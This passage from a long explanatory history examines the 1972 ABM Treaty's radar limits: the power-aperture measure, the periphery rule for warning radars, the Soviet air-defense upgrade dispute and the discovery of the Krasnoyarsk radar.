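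Ship and mobile radars have antennas of around ten square meters and need hundreds of kilowatts to cross the line. The SPY-1, which the US Navy designed for air defense, stayed well below it. The Union of Concerned Scientists collected published figures for several versions, along with others for the TPY-2, a transportable missile-defense radar. Multiplying its powers by its areas gives the following:

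| Radar | Mean power | Antenna area | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY-1A | 32 kW | about 12 m² | 0.38 million |
| SPY-1B and 1D | 58 kW | about 12 m² | 0.70 million |
| SPY-1D(V), in service from 2005 | at least 77 kW | about 12 m² | at least 0.92 million |
| TPY-2 | about 81 kW | about 9.2 m² | 0.75 million |
| Missile Site Radar (treaty value) | not stated | about 13 m² per face | 3 million |

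The SPY-1 figures are for one of the radar's four faces and are probably too high. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, gave an official value for Aegis of 485 kilowatt-square meters, or 0.485 million watt-square meters. With an antenna area of 12 square meters, that implies an emitted power of about 40 kilowatts. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that the higher published numbers may describe the transmitter's output before losses on the way to the antenna, and that the antenna's effective area may be less than 12 square meters. Statement F refers to emitted power, so the lower value is closer to what the treaty counted.

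Whichever figure is right, a single SPY-1 face was far below the limit. The counting rule could still matter for the most powerful version, because multiplying the area of all four faces by a mean power of 77 kilowatts would give 3.7 million, which is above the limit.

### How an outsider could estimate the product

Satellite images are the obvious way to find the area, but the observer has to measure the antenna, not the building around it. Johnson wrote that Safeguard's two radar buildings had about the same floor space, although the Missile Site Radar's antenna had only about a hundredth of the area of the other radar's. He concluded that the size of a radar building depends little on the size of its antenna.

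Measuring an antenna by its frame can overstate its area. The SPY-1 radar's frame is an octagon 4.06 meters high and 3.94 meters wide. Multiplying the height by the width gives 16 square meters, a third more than the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated from a published drawing of the antenna elements inside the frame.

Power is harder to measure because a photograph does not show it. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of transmitting and receiving modules in the antenna by the power each one emits. The TPY-2 has 25,344 modules, and an outside analyst estimated that each emits 3.2 watts on average, which gives the 81 kilowatts in the table. The count is precise, but the estimate for each module is much less certain, and any error in it changes the total by the same percentage.

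An observer can also measure the radar's signals once it is operating. An ideal antenna of area A concentrates its power in the direction of the beam by a factor of 4πA/λ², where λ is the wavelength. A receiver in the center of the beam, at distance R, therefore picks up a power per square meter of S = P·A/(λ²·R²). Rearranging this gives the treaty's quantity directly:

P·A = S·λ²·R²

An observer can calculate the product of the radar's power and antenna area without knowing either one separately. The observer measures the wavelength from the signal and calculates the distance from the locations of the radar and the receiver. Multiplying the strength of each pulse by the radar's duty cycle, the fraction of the time that it is emitting, gives the signal's mean strength.

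In practice, the receiver has to be in the main beam, which a phased array may point elsewhere. A real antenna also does not use its whole area equally well. The owner can run the radar below full power, too. If it normally operates at a quarter of its maximum duty cycle, the observer will calculate a quarter of its full product. Statements B and F refer to "mean emitted power" without specifying whether this is the everyday average or the highest the radar can sustain.

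A radar's power can change substantially without any outward sign, as the SPY-1's did. Between the 1A and the 1B, engineers roughly doubled the mean power by increasing the duty cycle, the share of time the radar spends transmitting, without changing the peak power. They also fitted a new antenna, but it looked much like the old one. An analyst with only photographs could easily have missed the upgrade, but someone recording the signals could have noticed the higher duty cycle.

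The capacity of a radar's power plant and cables provides another check, because a radar cannot emit more power on average than it draws. This capacity sets only an upper limit, and the average power emitted may be far lower, because the same supply runs the cooling equipment and computers, and a military site needs spare generators.

A radar under construction gives off no signals, and its power supply may not be in place yet, so an observer has to rely mainly on images. Images of an antenna of several hundred square meters are enough to show that the finished radar will almost certainly exceed three million watt-square meters, but images of a 13-square-meter antenna are not. The treaty's measure was therefore easiest to check on the largest radars, which were also the slowest to build, and hardest to check on compact ones.

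### What the measure left out

The power-aperture product describes how well a radar searches. Guiding an interceptor requires accurate tracking, for which Johnson gave a separate expression:

Track accuracy ~ P·A²·G·σ / (λ²·T)

Here G is the transmitting antenna's gain, the factor by which the antenna concentrates the transmitted power. Johnson's expression gives antenna area more weight than power. A radar of 100 kilowatts and 30 square meters and one of 300 kilowatts and 10 square meters both have a power-area product of three million watt-square meters. At the same wavelength, though, the first has three times the gain, so its value in Johnson's expression is nine times as high.

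The treaty's measure also omits wavelength. The width of a radar's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna four meters across and a wavelength of nine centimeters, similar to the SPY-1's, the beam is about 22 kilometers wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometers. At a wavelength of 70 centimeters, it would be 175 kilometers wide. A radar can locate a target to within a small fraction of its beam's width, but the longer wavelength still makes precise location much harder.

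A longer wavelength is better for searching. To a radar in its path, a warhead looks like a cone seen from the front. Johnson noted that the radar cross-section of a cone from that angle grows with the square of the wavelength, as long as the wavelength is smaller than the target. Going from nine to 70 centimeters would multiply the cross-section by about 60 and the range by almost three. Two radars with the same potential could therefore be good at different jobs. The treaty's benchmark was a short-wavelength guidance radar, but its limit applied equally to long-wavelength radars, which could search much farther with the same potential.

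Safeguard's designers also considered the receiver's quality, which Johnson included by dividing by the noise temperature T. Reducing T from 500 to 250 kelvins improves a search as much as doubling the antenna's area. The treaty omitted this factor, which would have been very hard to check from outside because it depends on electronics inside the building.

Computers and software were just as hard to see. Two radars could have identical antennas and transmitters, but only one might have the processors to follow a thousand objects and calculate intercepts. A radar's range also depends on how it divides its time. South Korean press reports put the TPY-2's range at about 600 kilometers when it guides interceptors and 1,800 to 2,000 kilometers when it watches for launches from a forward position. Both modes use the same hardware, and crews can convert the radar in eight hours or less by changing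 its software. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes the longer range mainly to the extra time the radar can spend on each target, though a missile whose engine is still burning may also give a stronger echo than a separated warhead.

A radar can save even more time if it uses data from another radar to narrow its search. The radar in the worked example searched a full steradian. If it searched only a hundredth of that area, its range would increase from 650 to about 2,000 kilometers, with no change in power or antenna. An early-warning radar could supply this data, as the Perimeter Acquisition Radar did for the Missile Site Radar in North Dakota. Statement F set no upper limit on the size of early-warning radars that met the treaty's rules on location and direction.

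## Where could large radars stand, and why did warning radars have to face outward?

The treaty limited where new early-warning radars could stand and which way they could face, but not their size. Article VI(b) of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* barred each party from deploying new ones "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Article III had separate rules for ABM radars. In the State Department's analysis, a radar that tracked targets or controlled interceptors was an ABM radar, and one that only gave early warning was not.

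### ABM radars inside the deployment areas

Around the capital, the treaty limited only the location of ABM radars, which had to stand inside six circles, each no more than three kilometers across. At a missile field, it limited their number and size. A country could have up to two large radars and eighteen smaller ones there, anywhere in the deployment area.

A circle three kilometers wide was just large enough for the radars the Soviets were building near Moscow. Dog House and a second large tracking radar, which NATO called Cat House, each transmitted from one antenna and received at another. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig 2002) puts the antennas 2.4 kilometers apart at Dog House and 2.8 at Cat House. A much smaller circle would have excluded both radars, whether or not the negotiators chose the figure for this reason.

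The State Department explained that phased-array ABM radars had to be inside one of the six circles no matter when they started operating. Dog House and Cat House were phased arrays, so they took up two of the circles. The older dish antennas that guided the interceptors could stay where they were, but any dish that began operating after May 26, 1972 also had to be inside a circle. The Soviets made little use of this allowance at first. According to a declassified CIA description, the Moscow system still had only 64 interceptors in mid-1979, at four launch sites that each had their own guidance radars, and the main addition since the treaty was Cat House, completed in late 1975.

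An analyst with satellite photographs could check the rule for the capital by finding the ABM radars and seeing whether six circles would cover them. The missile-field rule was harder to check, because the analyst had to both count the radars and estimate the power-aperture product of each small one. That rule applied only to the American site in North Dakota, because the Soviet Union never built a defense for its silos.

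The circles limited a radar's location but not its range. The Soviets later built a four-sided radar, which NATO called Pill Box, at Pushkino, about 50 kilometers from the center of Moscow. It covered every direction, and a powerful radar there could track warheads heading for targets well outside the 150-kilometer deployment area. The limit of 100 interceptors did more than the circles to keep Moscow's defense from spreading across the region.

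### What a radar on the border can see

An example shows how a warning radar's position limits the help it can give to a defense of the interior.

Suppose a missile flies 10,000 kilometers toward a city that lies 2,000 kilometers inside the border. On the path that needs the least energy, the flight takes about 32 minutes, and the warhead climbs to about 1,300 kilometers and comes down at about 7.2 kilometers per second. One radar stands on the border directly beneath this path, and another stands next to the city. Both face the incoming missile, and both are powerful enough to detect it as soon as it rises above the horizon. This happens when

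(R + h) cos ψ = R

where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometers), h is the warhead's altitude, and ψ is the angle at the Earth's center between the radar and the point directly below the warhead. For the border radar, the equation holds when the warhead is 1,280 kilometers up and ψ is 33.6 degrees, or about 3,740 kilometers along the ground. The table follows the warhead from there, ignoring the Earth's rotation and the slowing effect of the air.

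| Event | Ground distance to the city | Altitude | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border radar first detects the warhead | 5,740 km | 1,280 km | 19 min |
| City radar first detects it | 3,630 km | 1,200 km | 11 min |
| Warhead passes over the border radar | 2,000 km | 770 km | 5 min 40 s |
| A long-range interceptor could meet it | 500 km | 200 km | 1 min 20 s |

The border radar gives eight minutes more warning than the city radar. But once the warhead passes overhead, it is behind the border radar's antenna, and the radar can no longer follow it. This happens more than four minutes before an interceptor could reach the warhead. The city radar can follow the warhead until the interception. Podvig describes the same trade-off in a real case. When Russia lost a warning radar in Latvia in 1998, Pill Box could cover part of the gap, but with somewhat shorter warning times because it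 stood inside the country.

The rule did much less to limit the defense of targets near the border. If a city were only 200 kilometers inside the border, a warhead would pass over the border radar about 30 seconds before impact, so the radar could follow almost the whole engagement. Leningrad, close to Finland, was in this position.

An outward-facing radar at the border can still help defend a distant city by passing on its data, as the Perimeter Acquisition Radar did for its partner in North Dakota. If its estimate of the warhead's velocity is wrong by 10 meters per second, the predicted position will be off by only about 3.4 kilometers when the warhead reaches the city 340 seconds later. Podvig thinks this was probably the main job of the first two Soviet warning radars, at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula and Skrunda in Latvia. These Hen House radars supplied early-warning information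 to the Moscow defense even though their tracks were probably fairly rough, since they used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 meters and could not steer their beams up and down. The State Department had said only that the rule on where warning radars stood and faced would minimize such help to missile defenses.

The second reason for putting warning radars at the border was that an attacker could destroy them early there. Missiles reach the border before the interior, and a submarine may be able to fire from just offshore. The treaty also prohibited interceptors outside the deployment areas, so most border radars would have no missile defense. This vulnerability matters less for a warning radar, which is needed mainly to raise the alarm. A radar that guides interceptors has to survive until the last interception, so a government planning a nationwide defense would take a great risk by relying on radars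 at the border.

Large inland radars were also fragile, though less so than those on the border. An attacker who struck the border radars first would also give away the attack. Still, the rule made a forbidden defense easier to disrupt without making the radars useless for warning.

### What a photograph can show

A radar's location and direction are easy to see in satellite images. Podvig compiled a table of Soviet radar sites from satellite images that the American government had made public. He gives the position of the first Hen House at Skrunda to four decimal places of a degree, or about ten meters, and the directions of its two faces as 323 and 293 degrees, both roughly northwest. A Hen House antenna was 200 meters long and 20 meters high, so even a low-resolution image would show which way it faced. Podvig could only estimate the direction of four newer radars and had no coordinates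 for one of them, but he was working from public images decades after the treaty, while the two governments had their own satellites.

The purpose of a radar is much harder to determine. According to Podvig, the Soviets built the original Hen House to track satellites and then modified it for early warning. The two versions used the same wavelengths and had antennas of the same size, and NATO gave them the same name. Both versions stood at Balkhash in Kazakhstan and at Mishelevka near Irkutsk. A radar's use could also change. Between 1973 and 1978 the Soviets connected Dog House and Cat House, which they had built for missile defense, to the early-warning network.

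American officials made the same point when the Soviet side suggested classifying radars by their measurable features. *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, instructed the American delegation to reply that features visible to satellites gave "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for missile defense or early warning. An analyst had to consider the country's other equipment and how the parts might work together. The periphery rule avoided some of this difficulty because it made a new warning radar's legality depend on its position and direction. But the rule applied only to warning radars, so a government could still claim the space-tracking exception for an inland radar.

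### The terms the treaty left undefined

Article VI(b) does not specify how close to the border a radar must be to count as on the periphery. The large radar at Pechora, in northern Russia, was more than 300 kilometers from the Arctic coast, according to Podvig's coordinates. In its 1988 instructions, the United States did not object to that location, but it condemned the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border. A strict limit of, say, 50 kilometers would have been easy to check, but it might have ruled out sites that a country needed for practical reasons, such as firm ground, roads and electricity.

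"Oriented outward" is just as loose, because it describes the direction a radar faces, while the rule's purpose depended on how much home territory the radar covered. On a straight border, a face with a 110-degree field of view, like those of the newer Soviet warning radars, covers no home territory as long as it points within 35 degrees of straight out. The American Pave Paws warning radars had two faces and a combined view of 240 degrees. On a straight coast, 180 of those degrees would cover sea, leaving a 30-degree wedge of home territory on each side. If the radar could track warheads out to 2,000 kilometers, the two wedges together would cover about two million square kilometers, a quarter of the area of the contiguous United States.

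The 1988 instructions in Foreign Relations of the United States told the delegation how to respond if the Soviets complained that such a wide view made "oriented outward" meaningless. The delegation was to answer that coverage was "neither defined nor even mentioned" in the treaty, and that with a wide view, fewer sites were needed to watch the oceans. This was a fair reading of the text, but the State Department had justified the rule in 1972 by its effect on the defense of the interior, which depends on coverage. A limit on how many degrees of home territory a radar could cover would have fit that purpose better, though it would have been harder to check from a photograph.

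The rule also applied only to radars deployed "in the future". Article VI(b) has no provision for radars under construction at signing, unlike the freeze the United States had first proposed. Podvig lists a Hen House at Balkhash that began operating after 1972 and faced 60 degrees east of north. A line in that direction crosses more than 2,000 kilometers of eastern Kazakhstan and southern Siberia, so it is hard to call the radar outward-facing. The Soviets had started adding warning radars at Balkhash in 1967 or 1968, and if they were already building this one when they signed the treaty, they could have argued that it was exempt.

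Another question was whether the exemption covered only the old equipment or also the sites. American officials argued in 1988 that it covered the sites, which would let the United States put modern phased arrays at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control* (1986), an opinion article in the *Los Angeles Times*, had already rejected that view, pointing out that the treaty's permission to modernize applied to ABM components, which warning radars were not.

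### Warning radars in other countries

Article IX prohibited ABM components outside a country's own territory, but it did not cover warning radars. Article VI(b) prohibited new warning radars abroad by requiring each country to place them along the periphery of "its national territory". The State Department told Nixon that the article would have this effect and that existing radars abroad could remain. This restriction meant some loss of warning, because a radar on an ally's territory, closer to the launch sites, may detect missiles sooner.

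The rule tied the location of warning radars to national borders, which changed when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Radars on the former Soviet periphery were now in Latvia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. Latvia insisted on demolishing an unfinished radar at Skrunda, and wreckers brought the buildings down in May 1995. Under an agreement with Russia, the older Skrunda radar stopped operating in August 1998, which left a gap in coverage toward the North Atlantic. To fill it, Russia resumed work in March 1999 on a radar near Baranovichi that the Soviets had begun in 1982. The site had been near the Soviet Union's western edge but was now in independent Belarus. Negotiators in the Standing Consultative Commission had spent much of the 1990s trying to settle which of the new states had inherited the treaty.

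## Could air-defense radars and missiles get around the limits?

The treaty capped ABM interceptors but not anti-aircraft missiles, and the Soviet Union had thousands of those. An anti-aircraft battery works much like a small ABM site, using a radar to track the target and a missile to intercept it. If Soviet engineers could upgrade enough of these batteries to hit warheads, the country might get a nationwide missile defense without building new launch sites. American officials called this the "SAM upgrade" problem (SAM stands for surface-to-air missile).

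### How a large radar could help an anti-aircraft battery

A warhead is much faster than a bomber, which leaves a battery little time to respond. Suppose the battery's radar detects a target at distance D, and the battery needs a time τ to establish a track and launch. The interceptor then flies at an average speed u straight toward a target approaching at speed v. If they meet at distance x from the battery, the target has covered D − x in a time of τ + x/u, so

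x = (D − vτ) / (1 + v/u)

The table uses a detection distance of 200 kilometers, a delay of 15 seconds and an interceptor speed of 1.5 kilometers per second. These are round numbers for illustration, not the figures for any Soviet system. The last column doubles the detection distance.

| Range of the attacking missile | Its speed | Interception distance, detected at 200 km | Interception distance, detected at 400 km |
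|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 2.2 km/s | 68 km | 149 km |
| 900 km | 2.9 km/s | 53 km | 122 km |
| 4,600 km | 5.7 km/s | 24 km | 66 km |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | 16 km | 50 km |

Working alone, the battery can't intercept an intercontinental warhead until it is 16 kilometers away, so it can protect little beyond its immediate surroundings. A larger radar elsewhere can help by directing the battery's radar to a smaller patch of sky. Under the search-radar equation, a radar that searches a sixteenth as much sky in the same time can detect a target twice as far away. The battery could then intercept an intercontinental warhead about as far out as it could intercept a missile with a 900-kilometer range on its own. This roughly triples the interception distance and increases the area the battery can defend about tenfold.

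William Graham, a former science adviser to President Reagan, gave a similar figure for a real system, the American THAAD interceptor. He told a Senate subcommittee that outside sensors could let THAAD defend more than ten times as much area against missiles with ranges above about 1,500 kilometers (Graham 1998, *Defense of the United States, Its Forces, and Its Interests*). Graham was arguing for satellite sensors, but a large radar on the ground can also do part of this job.

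Even a missile that could reach a warhead might not destroy it. The SA-5, the main Soviet missile in the dispute, homed on the echo of a beam from its battery's own radar. An outside radar could help point the battery's radar at the warhead, but the battery's radar still had to keep its beam on that small, fast target until the missile reached it.

### The Tallinn system

The American worry began with satellite film from July 1964. *An enigma behind the curtain*, Manteuffel's history of the dispute, describes how analysts found two unfinished launch sites of an unfamiliar type, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and the other near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. The Tallinn site had positions for five batteries of six launchers each, but neither site contained any missiles or electronics. The analysts could not identify anything near either site that would need its own defense,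 which suggested a long-range system meant to protect a wide area. The system could have been meant for either bombers or missiles, because both would pass over these places on their way from America to Moscow.

In 1965 *NIE 11-3-65*, a National Intelligence Estimate by the CIA and other intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviets were probably deploying a long-range anti-aircraft system in the northwestern Soviet Union. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed and thought the new sites were more likely to be mainly for defense against missiles. A later CIA history, *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, traces the upgrade issue to this estimate.

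Much of the argument was about radars. The batteries had mechanically steered radars, similar to those of older anti-aircraft systems. CIA analysts argued that a missile defense would need large phased arrays like those being built near Moscow, and many of the new sites were out of range of those arrays. The military analysts agreed that the system would be much worse at defending a wide area without outside radars, but they thought a battery might still protect nearby targets.

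The missile was hard to judge from photographs. In February 1966 the CIA reported that it had a cluster of boosters and no wings, which suggested that it was built to fly very fast and above the atmosphere. By August 1967 the agency had decided that its analysts had misread a shadow and that the missile had wings, so it was meant to maneuver in the atmosphere. The CIA had also found no facilities for nuclear warheads at any of the sites, and most analysts thought the missile would need a nuclear warhead to destroy an incoming warhead.

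The military services still disagreed among themselves. In the 1967 estimate, the head of Air Force intelligence, Jack Thomas, wrote that the system probably could defend a wide area against missiles, even without help from the large radars. He pointed out that American analysts had picked up many Soviet radar signals they had not identified, and that some of these might guide the missile. The head of naval intelligence thought the system's capability was negligible.

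A CIA officer wrote afterward that these positions matched the services' own interests. The Air Force wanted new missiles because it had to get through Soviet defenses, while the Army would run any American missile defense. The Navy had less reason to worry because its submarines could fire from directions the Soviet defenses did not face. The officer's own agency was part of the dispute, and the services' interests don't make their arguments wrong. But Thomas's argument relied heavily on what the United States did not know.

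By October 1968 the intelligence agencies had named the missile the SA-5 and called it the largest Soviet defensive weapon program under way. *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968) estimated that there were about 60 complexes, nearly half of them operational, and forecast 100 operational ones by 1973. The agencies thought it unlikely that the SA-5 could already stop ballistic missiles or that the Soviets would modify it to do so, but they could not rule out that it already had this ability. The Army and Air Force recorded a dissent, but according to Manteuffel they softened their objections each year and dropped them in 1971.

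The dispute lasted so long because the program was so large. Manteuffel writes that the Soviets eventually built SA-5 batteries at more than 100 places, with 18 to 30 launchers at each, or at least 1,800 in all, compared with 64 ABM launchers around Moscow. The same concern appears in a top-secret 1969 memorandum, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, about a paper by a Colonel Wood. He had argued that the United States needed little intelligence on Soviet missile defenses because it could already overwhelm far more of them than analysts expected. He made an exception for a few developments, including an upgrade of the Tallinn system.

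The uncertainty also helped drive the American buildup. In November 1964, four months after the discovery near Tallinn, the United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each of its missiles. Manteuffel treats the Tallinn system as a main reason for the decision and puts the cost of buying Minuteman III, the first missile of this kind, at about $12 billion. The Moscow defense was another reason, but even a very hawkish 1968 Senate report held that the United States could defeat it without the new warheads.

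By March 1970, the concern was affecting American war plans. Kissinger told Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, by telephone that Strategic Air Command had assigned an enormous number of missiles to attack SA-5 sites. Its officers had also told Kissinger that they had found radars that made sense only with the SA-5. Kissinger thought a low limit on ABM systems would make the upgrade problem worse, presumably because converted anti-aircraft missiles would then matter more. Richardson replied that a low limit would make an upgrade easier to detect. He said that even the officials least worried about upgrades would offer no reassurance if the Soviets had enough radars to support one unnoticed. Richardson therefore saw limiting radars as a way to limit anti-aircraft missiles too.

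### Article VI(a) and the first definition of a forbidden test

In Article VI(a) of the treaty, each side promised not to give missiles, launchers or radars outside its ABM system "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The State Department gave modifying air-defense missiles as an example of what the first promise ruled out.

The treaty did not say how much capability against ballistic missiles an air-defense system could have. In its compliance report of February 1990, the administration of George H. W. Bush conceded that virtually any air-defense missile had some. It interpreted the treaty as forbidding only a "meaningful" capability, one with military significance. An outside observer cannot easily judge whether a capability is meaningful, because that depends on details such as the missile's guidance and the radar's computers. Tests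 are easier to observe, since they happen in the open at known test ranges.

A forbidden test would also have changed how many missiles counted toward the treaty's limits. Article II counted any missile "of a type tested in an ABM mode" as an ABM interceptor. If the Soviets had tested one SA-5 this way after signing the treaty, every SA-5 would in principle have counted as an ABM interceptor, putting the Soviet Union far over its limit. But the treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode".

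On April 7, 1972, the American delegation gave its own interpretation, printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*. The United States would consider a component tested in an ABM mode if, for example:

- a launcher fired an ABM interceptor
- a missile flew against a target on a path like that of a strategic ballistic missile, flew as part of an ABM test at the same range, or climbed higher than air defense requires
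- a radar measured such a target during re-entry, or took measurements as part of an ABM test at the same range

The statement exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation. But an air-defense radar can do this work while collecting the data its designers would need for an upgrade. Whether a radar was exempt therefore depended on why it was taking measurements, which American satellite photographs could not show. The Soviet side never accepted the statement as binding.

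In another unilateral statement, on July 28, 1970, the American delegation warned that the United States would regard any increase in anti-aircraft defenses around the Soviet Hen House warning radars as "inconsistent with an agreement". More anti-aircraft missiles would protect these radars from bombers and, if the missiles also worked against warheads, from a missile attack. A protected Hen House would be more useful for supporting a missile defense in a long battle. The final treaty did not prohibit such increases, so the Soviets could add ordinary anti-aircraft batteries around their warning radars.

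### The SA-5 radar at Sary Shagan

The lack of an agreed definition soon caused trouble. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed an SA-5 radar operating at Sary Shagan during ABM tests. The radar might have been tracking the interceptors for safety, or its designers might have been learning how it performed against warheads. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the activity stopped shortly afterward.

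The two sides then negotiated a definition and completed it in 1978, in the same agreed statement that recognized the Kamchatka test range. After they disagreed again about air-defense radars at Sary Shagan, they initialed a further understanding in 1985. The first two rows of the table show only the tests for radars. The terms in the last row come from press reports.

| Date | Rule | Who accepted it |
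|---|---|---|
| April 1972 | A radar must not measure a re-entering strategic target, or take measurements as part of an ABM test at the same range, except for safety or instrumentation | United States |
| 1978 | A radar must not guide an ABM interceptor, or track a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that is guiding one | Both |
| 1985 | Air-defense equipment at a range must not operate while ABM interceptors fly there or strategic missiles fly toward it, except for air safety or defense against hostile aircraft | Both |

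The 1978 definition was narrower than the American one. A radar that only tracked a warhead did not meet it, because an ABM radar also had to be guiding an interceptor at the time. The two sides covered part of the gap with separate promises not to test air-defense and ABM equipment at the same place and time, and not to use air-defense radars as instruments for measuring strategic missiles.

The 1985 understanding was easier to check because it mostly depended on when an air-defense radar was operating rather than what it was being used for. An analyst who recorded the radar's signals during an ABM test no longer had to work out what the radar was doing, unless the other side claimed an exception. A side that used an exception reportedly had to notify the other and explain in detail.

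In 1990 the Bush administration still charged that the Soviets had "probably" violated the ban on testing in an ABM mode by operating air-defense and ABM equipment together. It based the charge on the American interpretation from 1972 and acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the definition agreed in 1978. The joint operation was weak evidence of a treaty violation, but it gave some reason for concern, since repeatedly operating these radars during ABM tests could have taught Soviet engineers something useful even if it did not meet the 1978 definition.

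The tests of the 1970s did not come close to converting the SA-5 into an ABM system. A 1978 American government report on Soviet compliance concluded that an ABM capability would require much more testing, of a significantly different kind. According to the report, the Soviets would also have had to make extensive and observable changes to other parts of the system, which they had not done.

### The SA-10 and SA-12

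By the 1980s, American concern had moved to two newer systems. The SA-10 defended important places in the Soviet Union against bombers and cruise missiles. The SA-12 was a mobile system that protected troops against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles, and the Reagan administration called it "the key Soviet SAM system of concern".

The SA-12 was harder to judge than the SA-5 because its designers openly meant it to intercept some ballistic missiles. The treaty allowed this as long as the system could not stop strategic missiles. But there is no sharp physical difference between a tactical and a strategic warhead, and the two sides had not agreed on a speed or range at which a target became strategic. The United States was also upgrading its Patriot anti-aircraft missile to stop short-range missiles, so it had its own reasons not to interpret the treaty too strictly.

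In the reported tests, the larger version of the SA-12 was tested against the SS-12, a Soviet missile with a range of about 900 kilometers and the fastest and longest-range target used against either system. The submarine-launched Poseidon, the slowest strategic missile left in the American force, flew more than four times as far and about twice as fast. In the example above, a battery would intercept the slower missile at 53 kilometers and a missile of roughly Poseidon's range at 24. A successful test against an SS-12 would therefore have shown little about how the system would perform against American strategic missiles.

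The SA-12 seems to have had difficulty even with slower targets, reportedly intercepting its target in only one of 20 tests. This is weak evidence against the system, because early failures are common in missile programs and engineers can learn from them. But a country planning to rely on the SA-12 against a large strategic attack would have needed much better results, against faster targets. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, the Soviets could no longer use the SS-12 as a target, and later SA-12 tests used target missiles with ranges of no more than 500 kilometers.

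In 1990 the Bush administration still thought the SA-10 and SA-12 "may have some ABM capabilities", though it called the evidence insufficient. Neither it nor the Reagan administration had accused the Soviets of testing either system in an ABM mode.

### How far the radar limits closed the route

The argument that the upgrade threat was serious continued after the Cold War. Graham testified in 1998 that the Soviets had built the SA-5 to intercept both aircraft and ballistic missiles. He cited the memoirs of Grigory Kisun'ko, the chief designer of the Moscow ABM system, and a monograph by William T. Lee. He said the Soviets made the SA-5 effective by linking their radars together, using them for both early warning and battle management, and putting nuclear warheads on the interceptors.

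A nuclear warhead would have removed one of the CIA's main objections, and Kisun'ko was well placed to know about Soviet missile defense. But Graham was reporting his claims secondhand while urging Congress to deploy American defenses. He cited no test in which an SA-5 intercepted a strategic warhead, which would have been stronger evidence than a designer's intention.

Manteuffel concludes the opposite, that the SA-5 could not intercept ballistic missiles at all. He relies on what outsiders learned after the Soviets exported the system and after German unification brought some of the missiles under NATO control. This is better evidence about the missile than the photographs of the 1960s, but exported batteries are weaker evidence of what a nuclear-armed one could do with help from Soviet warning radars. The lack of any known realistic test is stronger evidence against Graham's claim. In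 a nationwide defense, warning radars would have had to send target data to hundreds of batteries within minutes, and Soviet commanders would have had little reason to trust such a system without testing it.

The treaty's radar limits did not prevent warning radars from giving this help. In the earlier example, a border radar could predict a warhead's position to within 3.4 kilometers. An air-defense radar 400 kilometers away would have to search only about half a degree in each direction to find the warhead. If the error were ten times as large, the radar would still have to search only about a thirtieth of a steradian, which is less than the example in the table assumes. Hen House radars gave rougher tracks, but the treaty did not limit the power of their replacements. SA-5 batteries also formed a barrier around the European part of the Soviet Union, and many of them were close to the border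 and the warning radars there.

The size limit also allowed improvements to the batteries' own radars. It matched Safeguard's Missile Site Radar, which was designed to guide ABM interceptors. An air-defense battery could therefore legally have a phased-array radar with as much power and antenna area, as long as its owner did not give it an ABM capability or test it in that role.

The limits were more effective at keeping such a defense from having a reliable network of large radars. The Soviets could not legally spread battle-management radars across the interior to track warheads until interception and take over when other radars failed. A defense built from upgraded batteries would have depended on a few exposed warning radars. Once an attacker destroyed those, each battery would again have had to find warheads by itself, leaving it only enough time to defend the area around it.

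## What happened at Krasnoyarsk?

In July 1983 an American reconnaissance satellite photographed a large phased-array radar under construction in central Siberia, more than 700 kilometers from the nearest Soviet border. It stood at Abalakovo, near the town of Yeniseysk, but the dispute took its name from Krasnoyarsk, the nearest big city. The radar faced northeast, across Soviet territory. It broke the periphery rule if its purpose was early warning, and ABM radars were illegal anywhere outside the permitted deployment areas and test ranges. The Soviet government claimed it would track objects in space, a use the treaty allowed at any location.

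### When construction began and how the Americans found it

According to Podvig, the Soviet government decided in September 1979 to build the radar, one of several of a new type that it called Daryal and NATO called Pechora. Officials approved the documents for this site in 1980, according to Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air*, a less well documented Ukrainian news article, so construction probably began that year or soon afterward. This fits the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, which reported that when American analysts found the site, they concluded that work had been going on for several years.

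American satellites had therefore missed the radar for about three years. The Los Angeles Times blamed cloudy weather and the long Arctic night, but these explain only part of the delay. The site is at about 58 degrees north, well south of the Arctic Circle, and gets about six hours of daylight even in midwinter. Clouds might hide it for weeks or months, but probably not for three years. The Americans may simply have paid little attention to the area. *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, says the satellite found the radar on "a routine sweep", which suggests that nobody had sent it to look for one. Analysts had reason to expect new warning radars near the border rather than inland, and in its first year or two a radar site can look like any other large foundation.

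Once the buildings were up, their size was enough to show that the radar exceeded the treaty's size limit. Podvig lists the Daryal transmitting antenna as 30 by 40 meters and the receiving antenna as 80 by 80 meters, in separate buildings. This probably explains why one newspaper described a 10-story structure and another a 22-story one. A radar with a 6,400-square-meter antenna exceeds the limit if it emits more than about 470 watts, so nobody needed to measure its power.

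In 1985 American officials expected the radar to begin operating in 1987 or 1988, but visitors in September 1987 judged it to be at least two years from completion. The whole project would have taken at least nine years. Outsiders discovered it after about three, which left them roughly six years or more to respond. If the Soviets had built it in five years, as the US Army did with the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, the same delay in detection would have left only about two.

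### How far was it from the border?

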